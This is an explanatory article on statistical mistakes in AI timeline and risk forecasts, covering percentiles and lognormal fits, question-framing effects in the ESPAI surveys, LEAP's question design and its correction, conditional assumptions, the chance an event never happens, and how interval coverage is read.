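# Common statistical errors when experts state AI forecasts as distributions

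## What it means to state an AI forecast as a distribution

An AI forecast is a claim about the future of artificial intelligence that someone could later check against events. Public forecasts mostly concern either the date on which some capability will arrive or the chance that AI will cause a disaster. The capability is often artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A forecaster who states a probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome. For an arrival date, this means a probability for next year, another for the year after, and so on, with the total, including any probability for "never", adding up to 100%.

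A disaster either happens before a fixed deadline or it doesn't, so a single probability is the whole distribution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people then alive die within five years. The median forecasts were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow. Forecasts for several deadlines are points on a rising curve. A forecast of an arrival date has the same kind of curve, though the catastrophe curve is still far below 100% in 2100.

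### Why one date is not enough

People who have spent years studying when advanced AI will arrive disagree by decades. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Habryka asked three researchers who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their middle estimates were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Different definitions cannot explain that gap, since all three were answering the same question. Sarma and colleagues report more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

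One person's forecast can contain nearly as much uncertainty. Forethought's early 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* describes a distribution published by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The distribution is for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls TED-AI. Kokotajlo's single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. If asked for one date, he could honestly have said "2028" or "2030", but neither answer would have revealed that 10% chance. Forethought adds that nearly everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean something like "between 3 and 5 years", which is a far narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

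Kokotajlo's views have moved since. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 post he co-wrote, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. "Likely" still leaves some probability for later years, and the assumption about a slowdown is part of the forecast. Press wording tends to omit both. Nine days later, the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) quoted experts as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives the early end of somebody's distribution, but not how much probability is there or how the rest is spread.

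### The running example

As a running example, suppose a forecaster gives some AI capability a 10% chance of arriving within the next 2 years, a 50% chance within 6 and a 90% chance within 18.

Each of the three percentages is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. The corresponding dates are percentiles, with 2 years as the 10th percentile, 6 years as the 50th and 18 years as the 90th. The 50th percentile, or median, is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, here 2 to 18 years. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event comes before this interval and a 10% chance that it comes after.

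The chance of arrival between two dates is the chance of arrival by the later date minus the chance of arrival by the earlier one. Here it is 40% for years 2 to 6 and also 40% for years 6 to 18, which averages 10% per year in the first period and a little over 3% per year in the second. Density is this rate at each moment instead of averaged over a period, and a graph of it shows which dates are more likely than others. This distribution is right-skewed, meaning that its probability is concentrated in the early years, with the rest spread over a long run of later ones. The tail is the far end of that run, where a small amount of probability is spread over many years.

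However, many densities fit the same three numbers. Someone has to choose a curve to determine how the 40% between years 2 and 6 is divided among those years and exactly where the peak falls.

The lognormal distribution is a common choice for waiting times. Let T be the number of years until the event. T is lognormal if its natural logarithm, ln T, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because the normal distribution is symmetric and equal steps in ln T are equal multiples of T, the event is as likely to arrive in less than a third of the median time as after more than three times the median.

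The two parameters follow from the stated percentiles. Half the probability lies below μ on the logarithmic scale, and taking logarithms leaves the order of the dates unchanged, so the median of T is e^μ. The forecaster's median is 6 years, which gives μ = ln 6 ≈ 1.792. On any normal curve the 90th percentile lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the centre. Here that distance is ln 18 − ln 6 = ln 3, and therefore

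σ = ln 3 / 1.2816 ≈ 0.857.

The 10th percentile must lie equally far below the centre, at ln 6 − ln 3 = ln 2, which matches the 2 years the forecaster stated. The fit is exact only because 6 is three times 2 and 18 is three times 6. If the forecaster had said 2, 6 and 15 years, no lognormal could have passed through all three points, and another family of curves might have fitted better.

With the curve in place, the remaining terms have values too.

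| Term | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability | Chance that the event has happened by a date | 10% by year 2, 50% by year 6, 90% by year 18 |
| Density | How thickly probability lies around a date | About 11% per year at the peak, 8% at year 6, 1% at year 18 |
| 80% interval | From the 10th to the 90th percentile | 2 to 18 years |
| Mode | The single most likely date, where the density peaks | About 2.9 years |
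| Median | The date by which arrival is as likely as not | 6 years |
| Mean | The probability-weighted average date | About 8.7 years |
| Skew | Which side has the longer stretch | Right: the interval runs 4 years below the median and 12 above |

The mode, the median and the mean could each be called "the forecast date", but here the mean is three times as far off as the mode. The probability of arrival by the mode is only about 20%. By the mean it is about 67%, because a small chance of very late arrival raises the average considerably. If a listener hears "six years" and imagines five to seven, that range holds only about 16% of the probability.

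The forecaster gave the interval and the median in the table. The mode, the mean and the density come from the lognormal, which also assumes, though the forecaster didn't say so, that the event will eventually happen. If there is some chance it never happens, the mean has no finite value.

### Where public forecasts come from

Many forecasts begin as one person's remark, usually a year or a phrase. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later, according to Forethought, he described a similar level of capability as possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. He attached no percentages to these statements, though one could read a mode and a high percentile into them. Similarly, a heading in Mowshowitz's (2026) round-up, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, states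 that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which could mean a 51% chance or a 90% one. Kokotajlo is unusual in publishing whole curves for several milestones.

Expert surveys collect a few numbers from each of many people. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the 2023 round, with 2,778 researchers. Each respondent to a timing question gave three pairs of a date and a probability. Half of them received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half received the dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years after the survey, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, which is a right-skewed curve, to each person's three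 points and averaged the curves. The resulting forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts has since released a 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The smooth ESPAI curve is partly the analysts' work, because both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, publishes simpler summaries, mostly medians and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles), along with the panel's written reasons. It puts questions to a standing group of experts and to "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

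A simulation model, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), turns assumptions into arrival dates for milestones such as full automation of coding and superintelligence. Modellers give each uncertain input a range of values, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and collect the arrival dates into a distribution. That distribution may differ from what the modellers believe. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the model's outputs separately from the "all-things-considered" forecasts of the group's members, which adjust for whatever the model leaves out. In January 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, set his own median for full automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

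Forecasting platforms combine predictions from anyone willing to make them into a running community forecast. On Metaculus, the best-known platform for AI questions, users enter whole distributions and the site displays a summary. An early-2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1,499 forecasters, a median of April 2030, quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038, and 1.7% of the probability after December 2199, the last date on the scale. Few individuals or surveys publish that last figure, and without it readers can't tell how much probability a forecast puts after the last date shown. The quartiles enclose 50% of the probability, so readers can't compare them directly with Kokotajlo's 80% interval to judge who is more certain.

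### Faults in a forecast, and forecasts that turn out wrong

A forecast would contradict itself if the forecaster of the running example added "and 40% within 10 years", since the event cannot be less likely to have happened by year 10 than by year 6. Contradictions in actual forecasts are less obvious. Besides HLMI, ESPAI has a milestone called "full automation of labor" (FAOL), at which machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be at or near FAOL. Yet Grace and colleagues found medians of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. They do not know why, but suggest that the wording may be responsible or that respondents saw less connection between the two milestones. Since 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL, the combined answers can conflict even if no individual's answers do.

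Other forecasts are consistent but omit something readers need to interpret them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a heading gives the experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050. The text below it explains that this median is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Anyone who quotes only the heading omits this condition and the substantial chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

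A forecast may also imply more than its author believes. Habryka's dialogue opens with curves for the three researchers, which he warns are very rough and not very robust in the tails. A reader could still measure a curve's height at 2070 and get a precise-looking number that none of the three had considered.

The last fault is other people's. When the AI Futures Project released its new model, several newspapers reported how far its forecast had slipped. According to the AI Futures Project, they had compared the group's old mode with a date that the new model produced when every input sat at its median. In a right-skewed distribution the mode usually comes well before the median, so a comparison of that sort can show a delay even when nobody has changed their mind. (The forecasters had in fact moved later, but by less than the comparison implied.)

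An expert can state a forecast correctly and still be wrong about the world. In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast now looked too low, but the experts had stated it properly, with a clear quantity and deadline.

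A badly stated forecast can also name the right year by luck, and a single surprise does not prove a distribution wrong. If the capability in the running example arrives in year 20, it does so in a period to which the forecaster gave a 10% chance. Only a long record of such forecasts could show whether those 10% chances come up about one time in ten, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Readers can, however, find a contradiction or a missing condition as soon as the forecast is published.

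## Writing the question: the event, the conditions and the chance of never

The running example gives "some AI capability" a 50% chance of arriving within 6 years. Nobody could check this forecast as written. A reader would first need to know which event the forecaster means, what the forecaster assumes about the world in the meantime, whether the event might never happen, and what the 50% is a percentage of. A 2025 report on a panel of several hundred AI experts got the last of these wrong.

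### Defining the event

ESPAI's HLMI and LEAP's AGI are very different events, even though their forecast dates are close. ESPAI's median for HLMI was 2047, and LEAP's experts gave 2050 for AGI in the panel's eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026. The HLMI question, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints in full, covers every task, including plumbing and surgery as well as programming. LEAP's question leaves out physical work. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour and still qualify.

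A system could therefore pass LEAP's test even if it couldn't fold a shirt and cost four times as much as the people it outperformed. Any system that met the HLMI definition would also pass LEAP's test if it were on sale. LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date for a much easier event, and answered two and a half years further into the AI boom, so the two groups disagree by more than the difference between their dates.

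The definition changes within LEAP's announcement. A footnote describes the AGI year as the first in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher standard than that of the 90th-percentile professional, and "the vast majority" is vaguer than 90% in every occupation. The footnote may be a loose summary, but anyone who quotes it attaches the year 2050 to a different event.

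A few words can decide whether an event counts as having happened. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A similar milestone in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) requires the AI to solve a long-standing problem "without more input from humans". A proof that mathematicians and an AI system produced together would meet LEAP's condition but not ESPAI's.

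Readers most easily overlook the words that separate what machines could do from what they are doing. ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL questions both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". A narrower task, such as folding laundry, counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. All these conditions could be met without anyone losing a job. Yet a comment under the essay *The case for AGI by 2030* reports the FAOL result as a 50% chance of "AI automating all human jobs by 2116", which most people would read as a forecast about employment.

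### Asking for dates or asking for probabilities

Even with the event fixed, the form of the question changes the answer. ESPAI's two framings are "fixed probabilities", in which respondents supplied the years, and "fixed years", in which they supplied the probabilities. Each person kept the same framing throughout the survey, which, as Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, explains, was meant to reduce confusion. Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting or averaging. The medians were these:

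| Median answer in the 2023 ESPAI | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

(The last row mixes 40 and 50 years because of a slip in the 2016 survey, which the later rounds kept for consistency.)

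People who gave dates put the 50% point for HLMI 20 years away. People who gave probabilities put HLMI at only 30% by year 20 and did not reach 50% until year 40. The curves published by Grace and colleagues show the same pattern, with the 50% date at 17 years under fixed probabilities and 34 years under fixed years, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The headline year of 2047 combines the two groups' answers and matches neither group's date. The gap between the framings is also wider than the 13-year shift in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

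The effect appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, including for milestones much more ordinary than HLMI. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that the job would be fully automated by 2043, while about 85% of those who gave dates put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues measure this effect but do not explain it. Respondents may treat the offered dates as hints, which would explain the result for the retail salesperson but not for FAOL. Someone who would have said "ten years" might see 10, 20 and 50 on the page, take these to be the sensible range, and put 50% near the middle, which for the retail salesperson was 2043. For FAOL, the offered dates all fall before the 70 years that the other group named for the 50% point, so hints should have pulled forecasts earlier. But the people who supplied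 probabilities gave later forecasts, reaching 10% by year 50, while the other group reached that level by year 40.

The percentages themselves may also explain part of the difference between the two framings. Someone asked to name a date for "90%" has to imagine that the event has almost certainly happened by then, and may pick a nearer date because one 300 years off feels absurd. Someone asked about "within 50 years" can simply enter 10%. If this is right, the fixed-probabilities framing pushes doubters towards earlier dates than they believe, while the fixed-years framing lets them express doubt comfortably. This is a conjecture, but it would explain the difference for both FAOL and retail.

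The data don't show which framing is closer to what respondents really think. The best remedy is to put both forms to the same person and let them resolve the conflict. A forecaster who gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2, 6 and 18 years should also say, without looking at any curve, how likely the event is within 10 years. ESPAI couldn't do this because nobody saw both framings, but it can show how large the conflict is, which a survey with only one framing would have hidden. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024 and writes that the questions have been almost identical every year, so anyone who uses that round's headline dates should first look for the results split by framing.

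### Every task or every occupation

The two columns of the table differ even more than the two framings do. By year 20 the median chance is 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The gap also appears in the combined forecasts from three surveys, where the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 2061 and 2138 in 2016, 2060 and 2164 in 2022, and 2047 and 2116 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues give two differences in the text around the questions as possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars and collapses, which would make their dates later. The raw answers suggest that this can't be the main reason. For the assumption alone to explain the drop from 30% by year 20 for HLMI to 2% for FAOL, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption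 big enough to stop AI within 20 years above 90%. Using the mean answers, 35% and 12%, they would still have to put it at about 65%.

The other difference is that, before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. The largest group of these write-in answers (91) was in computing and mathematics. Someone who has just thought hard about the job that will be hardest to automate will probably take the word "all" more seriously than someone who reads "every task" without having done so. This explanation is more plausible than the first, but it also seems incomplete. In the survey's chart of milestones, surgeons and AI researchers come later than HLMI, although the questions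 about them mention no other job. The word "occupation" apparently makes respondents think of something harder to automate than the tasks that make it up.

The two results are so far apart that what "the experts" seem to believe depends on which one is quoted. Adamczewski found that people have reported the HLMI figure far more widely. The comment about "all human jobs" instead cited 2116 as evidence that experts are much more conservative than AI companies, and didn't mention 2047. Adamczewski proposes merging the two sets of answers into one forecast, with a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This would stop people from picking the figure they like, but hardly anyone thinks full automation will come in 2073, and he is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement. Giving both figures with the wording of their questions takes one more sentence and leaves out less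 information.

### The assumptions

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds. The mild condition in ESPAI's HLMI question rules out something like a nuclear war but allows for ordinary obstacles, such as a fall in investment. It is unclear whether it rules out a government ban on training large models, which would disrupt AI research but not science in general. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which excludes a ban but allows for wars, recessions and chip shortages. A forecaster might also assume that development goes "as fast as technically feasible". This removes nearly every obstacle except the difficulty of the problem, so the same person should give earlier dates under this assumption than under the other two.

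These clauses look like small print, and people drop them accordingly. Suppose that the running example assumes no deliberate slowdown. Suppose also that its author thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and that if one happens the capability has only a 10% chance of arriving within 6 years. The author's overall chance of arrival within 6 years is then

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%.

Quoting "50% within 6 years" without the condition that there is no deliberate slowdown makes the event seem as likely as not, when the author thinks it probably won't happen by then. Readers can't correct the figure without the two further numbers, which forecasters seldom publish. The omission is worse for policymakers, because they might choose a deliberate slowdown. The forecast describes what happens if they don't, but without the condition it reads as what will happen whatever they do.

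Dropping a clause also does more harm at longer horizons. If a disruption on the scale of a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that one has happened is about 6% after 6 years, 17% after 18 and 39% after 50. The clause therefore hardly matters for a 10% date a few years away, but it matters a great deal at 50 years, where the median respondent placed the 90% date for HLMI.

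Conditional forecasts are still useful, because people who disagree about whether something will happen can compare views on what would follow if it did. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, asked for predictions of faster AI progress and its effects on society, given several hypothetical developments. LEAP's reports separate conditional forecasts from unconditional ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists estimated the payment that American chatbot users would want for giving up AI for a month. The unconditional median for 2026 was about $450, and the forecast for 2030 was $1,500 if AI progress is rapid. A reader who misses that condition will conclude that experts expect the value to more than triple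 in four years, when they forecast this only for rapid progress.

### The chance of never

Most arrival forecasts contain a condition that nobody writes down, which is that the event happens at all. Suppose that the author of the running example, when someone finally asks, puts the chance that the capability never arrives at 20%, and meant the three dates to hold only if it does arrive. Every cumulative probability then shrinks by a fifth:

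chance of arrival by year t = 0.8 × (chance of arrival by year t, if it ever arrives).

The chance within 6 years falls from 50% to 40%, so 6 years is no longer the median. The new median is the date at which the original curve reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. On a normal curve that point lies 0.319 standard deviations above the centre, which gives

6 × e^(0.857 × 0.319) ≈ 7.9 years.

| | If arrival is certain | With a 20% chance of never |
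|---|---|---|
| Chance within 2 years | 10% | 8% |
| Chance within 6 years | 50% | 40% |
| Chance within 18 years | 90% | 72% |
| 10% date | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| Median | 6 years | 7.9 years |
| 90% date | 18 years | None |
| Mean | About 8.7 years | Infinite |

The early dates barely move, but the curve levels off at 80%, so the forecast has no 90th percentile date and therefore no 80% interval. A 40% chance of never would push the median out to nearly 14 years, and at 50% there would be no median. Anyone who states a median date is therefore also claiming that the event is more likely than not to happen eventually.

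If there is any chance that an event never happens, the mean time until it happens can't serve as a forecast, because it averages in an endless wait and is therefore infinite or, as some put it, undefined. Koby Lewis makes this point in an April 2026 LessWrong post, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* A "two-year timeline" could refer to the mean or to some percentile. According to the news aggregator Pulse Augur's summary, Lewis argues that the median or another percentile is more common and more practical, since the expected value is undefined if AGI might never come. A percentile still gives a date as long as the chance that AGI ever arrives is higher than that percentile.

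ESPAI did not ask whether an event would never happen, so respondents who wanted to say so typed "never" into a box meant for a number. In 2022 the analysts replaced these answers with the largest number of years that any other respondent had given. In 2023 they used 100,000,000 years. According to Grace and colleagues, the choice hardly affects the published curves, because their method averages probabilities rather than dates. It does affect averages of the dates. The mean answer for the 90% date of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Four answers of "never" among the 875 people in that framing are enough to produce a mean that large.

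Someone who thinks that HLMI has a 20% chance of never arriving has no 90% date, and must either write "never" or make one up. If the question instead fixes the years and asks for probabilities, the same person can answer honestly, but the analysts can't tell whether the missing probability belongs to later dates or to no date at all. The curve they fit puts all of it on later dates. This may explain why, when Adamczewski reran the original analysis, the combined FAOL curve did not reach 80% until 2843. By 2500 most of the individual curves are close to 100%, but a substantial minority remain far lower. Respondents are unlikely to have meant to forecast the twenty-ninth century. More likely, a good number of them doubted that FAOL would ever happen and had nowhere to say so.

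LEAP's Wave 8 handled this better by splitting the question. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happens. Experts and superforecasters both put the probability at 80%. Under that assumption, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

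The condition attached to 2050 is therefore narrower than "if AGI arrives". It is that a majority of the panel recognises AGI, under LEAP's definition, before 2100. To get a forecast without the condition, one can multiply the two parts as though a single expert had given both medians. That makes 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median then falls somewhere in the late 2050s, and there is no 90% date this century. (The result is approximate, since the median expert on one part need not be the median expert on the other.)

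The remaining 20% includes more than the chance that AGI never arrives. It also covers AGI arriving in, say, 2110, and a system that meets the definition while most of the panel denies it. A cleaner question would ask separately for the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 and the chance that it never does. But many people can't tell those two apart, and for most purposes readers only need the chance that AGI won't arrive before 2100.

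### A percentage of what?

LEAP uses its own panel as the judge because no instrument can detect AGI, and even in 2030 people may disagree about whether AI progress since 2025 was slow or fast. Forecasters can't be rewarded for accuracy on a question that nobody can settle. Asking what the panel will say in 2030 makes the question scorable, but it also changes what the answer means, and the panel's first report doesn't reflect that change.

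In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. Experts' answers averaged 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The white paper by Murphy and colleagues and the public announcement presented these figures as probabilities, as if the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

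Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected in November 2025, using an election as a comparison. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might well have an 80% or 90% chance of winning, rather than 55%. Likewise, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, however sure the panelist is of that estimate.

Another forum writer, titotal, then showed that three different questions had become mixed up. The text reported the probability that progress would be rapid. A footnote described the probability that the panel would most often choose "rapid". The survey itself had asked for the share of the panel that would choose it. These have different answers even for a perfect reasoner. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress 23% likely. The forecaster also expects the panel to choose "rapid" with a probability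 of 90% if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

When a question asks what share of panelists would choose an answer, the best forecast also depends on how the organisers score it, which few people filling in a long survey will work out. Suppose that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% in any other. If the organisers penalise squared error, as LEAP does, the forecaster should give the average of the possible shares, again 36%. If they penalise absolute error, the forecaster should give the median share, which is 20%.

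The published figure of 23% could come from a forecaster who thinks rapid progress very unlikely or from one who gives it one chance in three. Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, *b* the share that would choose it otherwise, and *s* the forecast share. The implied probability of rapid progress is (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). If *s* is 23%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 20%, that probability is about 4%. Lowering *b* to 5% raises it to 21%, and also lowering *a* to 60% raises it to 33%.

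Bouchard separately complained that the report also left out the words "best matching". Even in the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person 8 hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Panelists who expected less than this had no lower option to choose, so the 28% for "slow" includes every future below that level and is not a forecast that those particular things will happen.

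The institute accepted both points. By early December 2025 it had changed the white paper and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the question. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid no matter what can still usefully forecast what colleagues will say, and that the institute can reward that forecast for accuracy. The team added that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. That is fair, since this was one of 18, but few of the others dealt with AI progress as a whole, and the report had used this one to contrast its experts with the leaders of AI companies.

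The correction fixed the description of the question but not the data. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had read the question as asking for a probability. If others did the same, the average mixes forecasts of a share with forecasts of a chance, and rewording the description can't separate them. titotal suggested first asking for the probability of each scenario, which can't be scored but is what readers want to know, and then asking separately which scenario the panel will choose most often, or what share would choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. Wave 8's AGI question already does part of this by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree. Its 80% is therefore a probability, but only of the panel's verdict.

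Even correct percentages can cause the same confusion between a probability and a share of people when they appear close together. Wave 8 also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. Experts gave level 8 an average probability of 35%. Among experts who had also answered the question nine months earlier, the share who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. An expert who gives level 8 a probability of 35% and every other level a lower one counts towards the 53%, even though that expert thinks AI will probably end up at another level.

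## Giving a range: what an interval covers and whether it is wide enough

Suppose the forecaster in the running example tells a journalist that the capability is "2 to 18 years away" and leaves out the percentages. The journalist must then guess how much probability lies between the two dates. Forecasters commonly use 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, and each reading gives a different forecast.

### One range, three forecasts

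If the curve is lognormal, the median is 6 years on every reading, because 6 is the square root of 2 × 18. Only σ changes. The upper end of the range is three times the median, so

σ = ln 3 / z,

where z is the distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of a normal curve to the edge of the interval. It is 1.28 for an 80% interval, 1.64 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%.

| "2 to 18 years" read as | σ | Chance of arrival within 1 year | Chance of waiting over 40 years |
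|---|---|---|---|
| An 80% interval | 0.86 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| A 90% interval | 0.67 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| A 95% interval | 0.56 | 0.07% | 0.04% |

A journalist who wrongly assumes the interval covers 95% will still report the right median, so the error is easy to miss. But it lowers the implied chance of waiting more than 40 years from about 1 in 75 to about 1 in 2,800. This matters most to people who have to plan for an unusually early or late arrival.

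Even careful work often gives a range without stating the probability that it contains the answer. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked the forecasts he had made as a member of the LEAP panel. He had predicted that the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 would be 6 hours long, with a range of about 5 to 9. The 80% is the AI's success rate, and the article doesn't give the probability that the answer lies between 5 and 9 hours.

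When a forecaster enters a range without saying what percentage it covers, the software assumes one. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, "2 to 18" creates a lognormal with a 90% interval, according to an older version of its documentation. Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, also uses 90% for lognormals, but for another type of input it treats the two numbers as the full range of possible values. Health researchers usually publish 95% intervals, so *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, Vivarium Research's guide for people who build health simulations, explains how to make a lognormal from a 95% interval. Each convention is reasonable, but copying the same two numbers from one tool to another can change the forecast.

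The solution is to convert the range before entering it. The running example's 80% interval of 2 to 18 years is the same forecast as a 50% interval of 3.4 to 10.7 years, a 90% interval of 1.5 to 25 years, or a 95% interval of 1.1 to 32 years. The forecaster should type the 90% interval, "1.5 to 25", into Squiggle.

Quartiles cause the largest errors because they enclose only half the probability. LEAP's experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it arrives this century. Entering those dates in Squiggle as "13 to 39" years from 2026 changes the 25% chance by 2039 to 5%. Writing "10th percentile: 2 years; 90th percentile: 18 years" prevents these mistakes and takes hardly more space than "2 to 18 years".

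Even when told the percentage, readers can misjudge how probability is spread inside the range. Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, gave students ranges for the yearly rainfall in invented towns. The ranges covered 60%, 75%, 90% or 95% of years, but all implied the same bell curve. The students then estimated the chance of rainfall within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. After seeing the high-coverage ranges, they more often gave answers that fitted a flat curve or one too spread out.

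Treating all years in the range as equally likely would distort a right-skewed forecast more. If the 80% in the running example were spread evenly between years 2 and 18, the chance of arrival by year 6 would be 30% instead of 50%. Stating the median along with the range corrects this.

### Four ranges that look alike

A "95% range" in a report on AI forecasts may describe one person's uncertainty, the spread of opinion among experts, the sampling error in an average, or the error in a fitted trend. These ranges can differ greatly in width. If a thousand experts all submitted the running example, they would agree completely and their average would have no sampling error, but each would still give a 10% chance to a wait of more than 18 years.

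The published ESPAI charts include a 95% bootstrap band around the average curve. To make it, analysts randomly draw a new sample from the original respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculate the average. They repeat this many times and keep the middle 95% of the results. The band shows how much the average might have differed if the survey had happened to reach other researchers. Surveying four times as many people would halve its width, even if respondents disagreed as much as before and were just as unsure.

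Adamczewski considers this band secondary because ESPAI's large samples make the average quite precise. He shows the middle half of individual forecasts instead. With the HLMI and FAOL answers combined, that half runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. A quarter of the experts are below 1% and another quarter above 60%. By 2103 the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. He also tried a band containing 95% of the individual curves, and it covered almost the entire chart.

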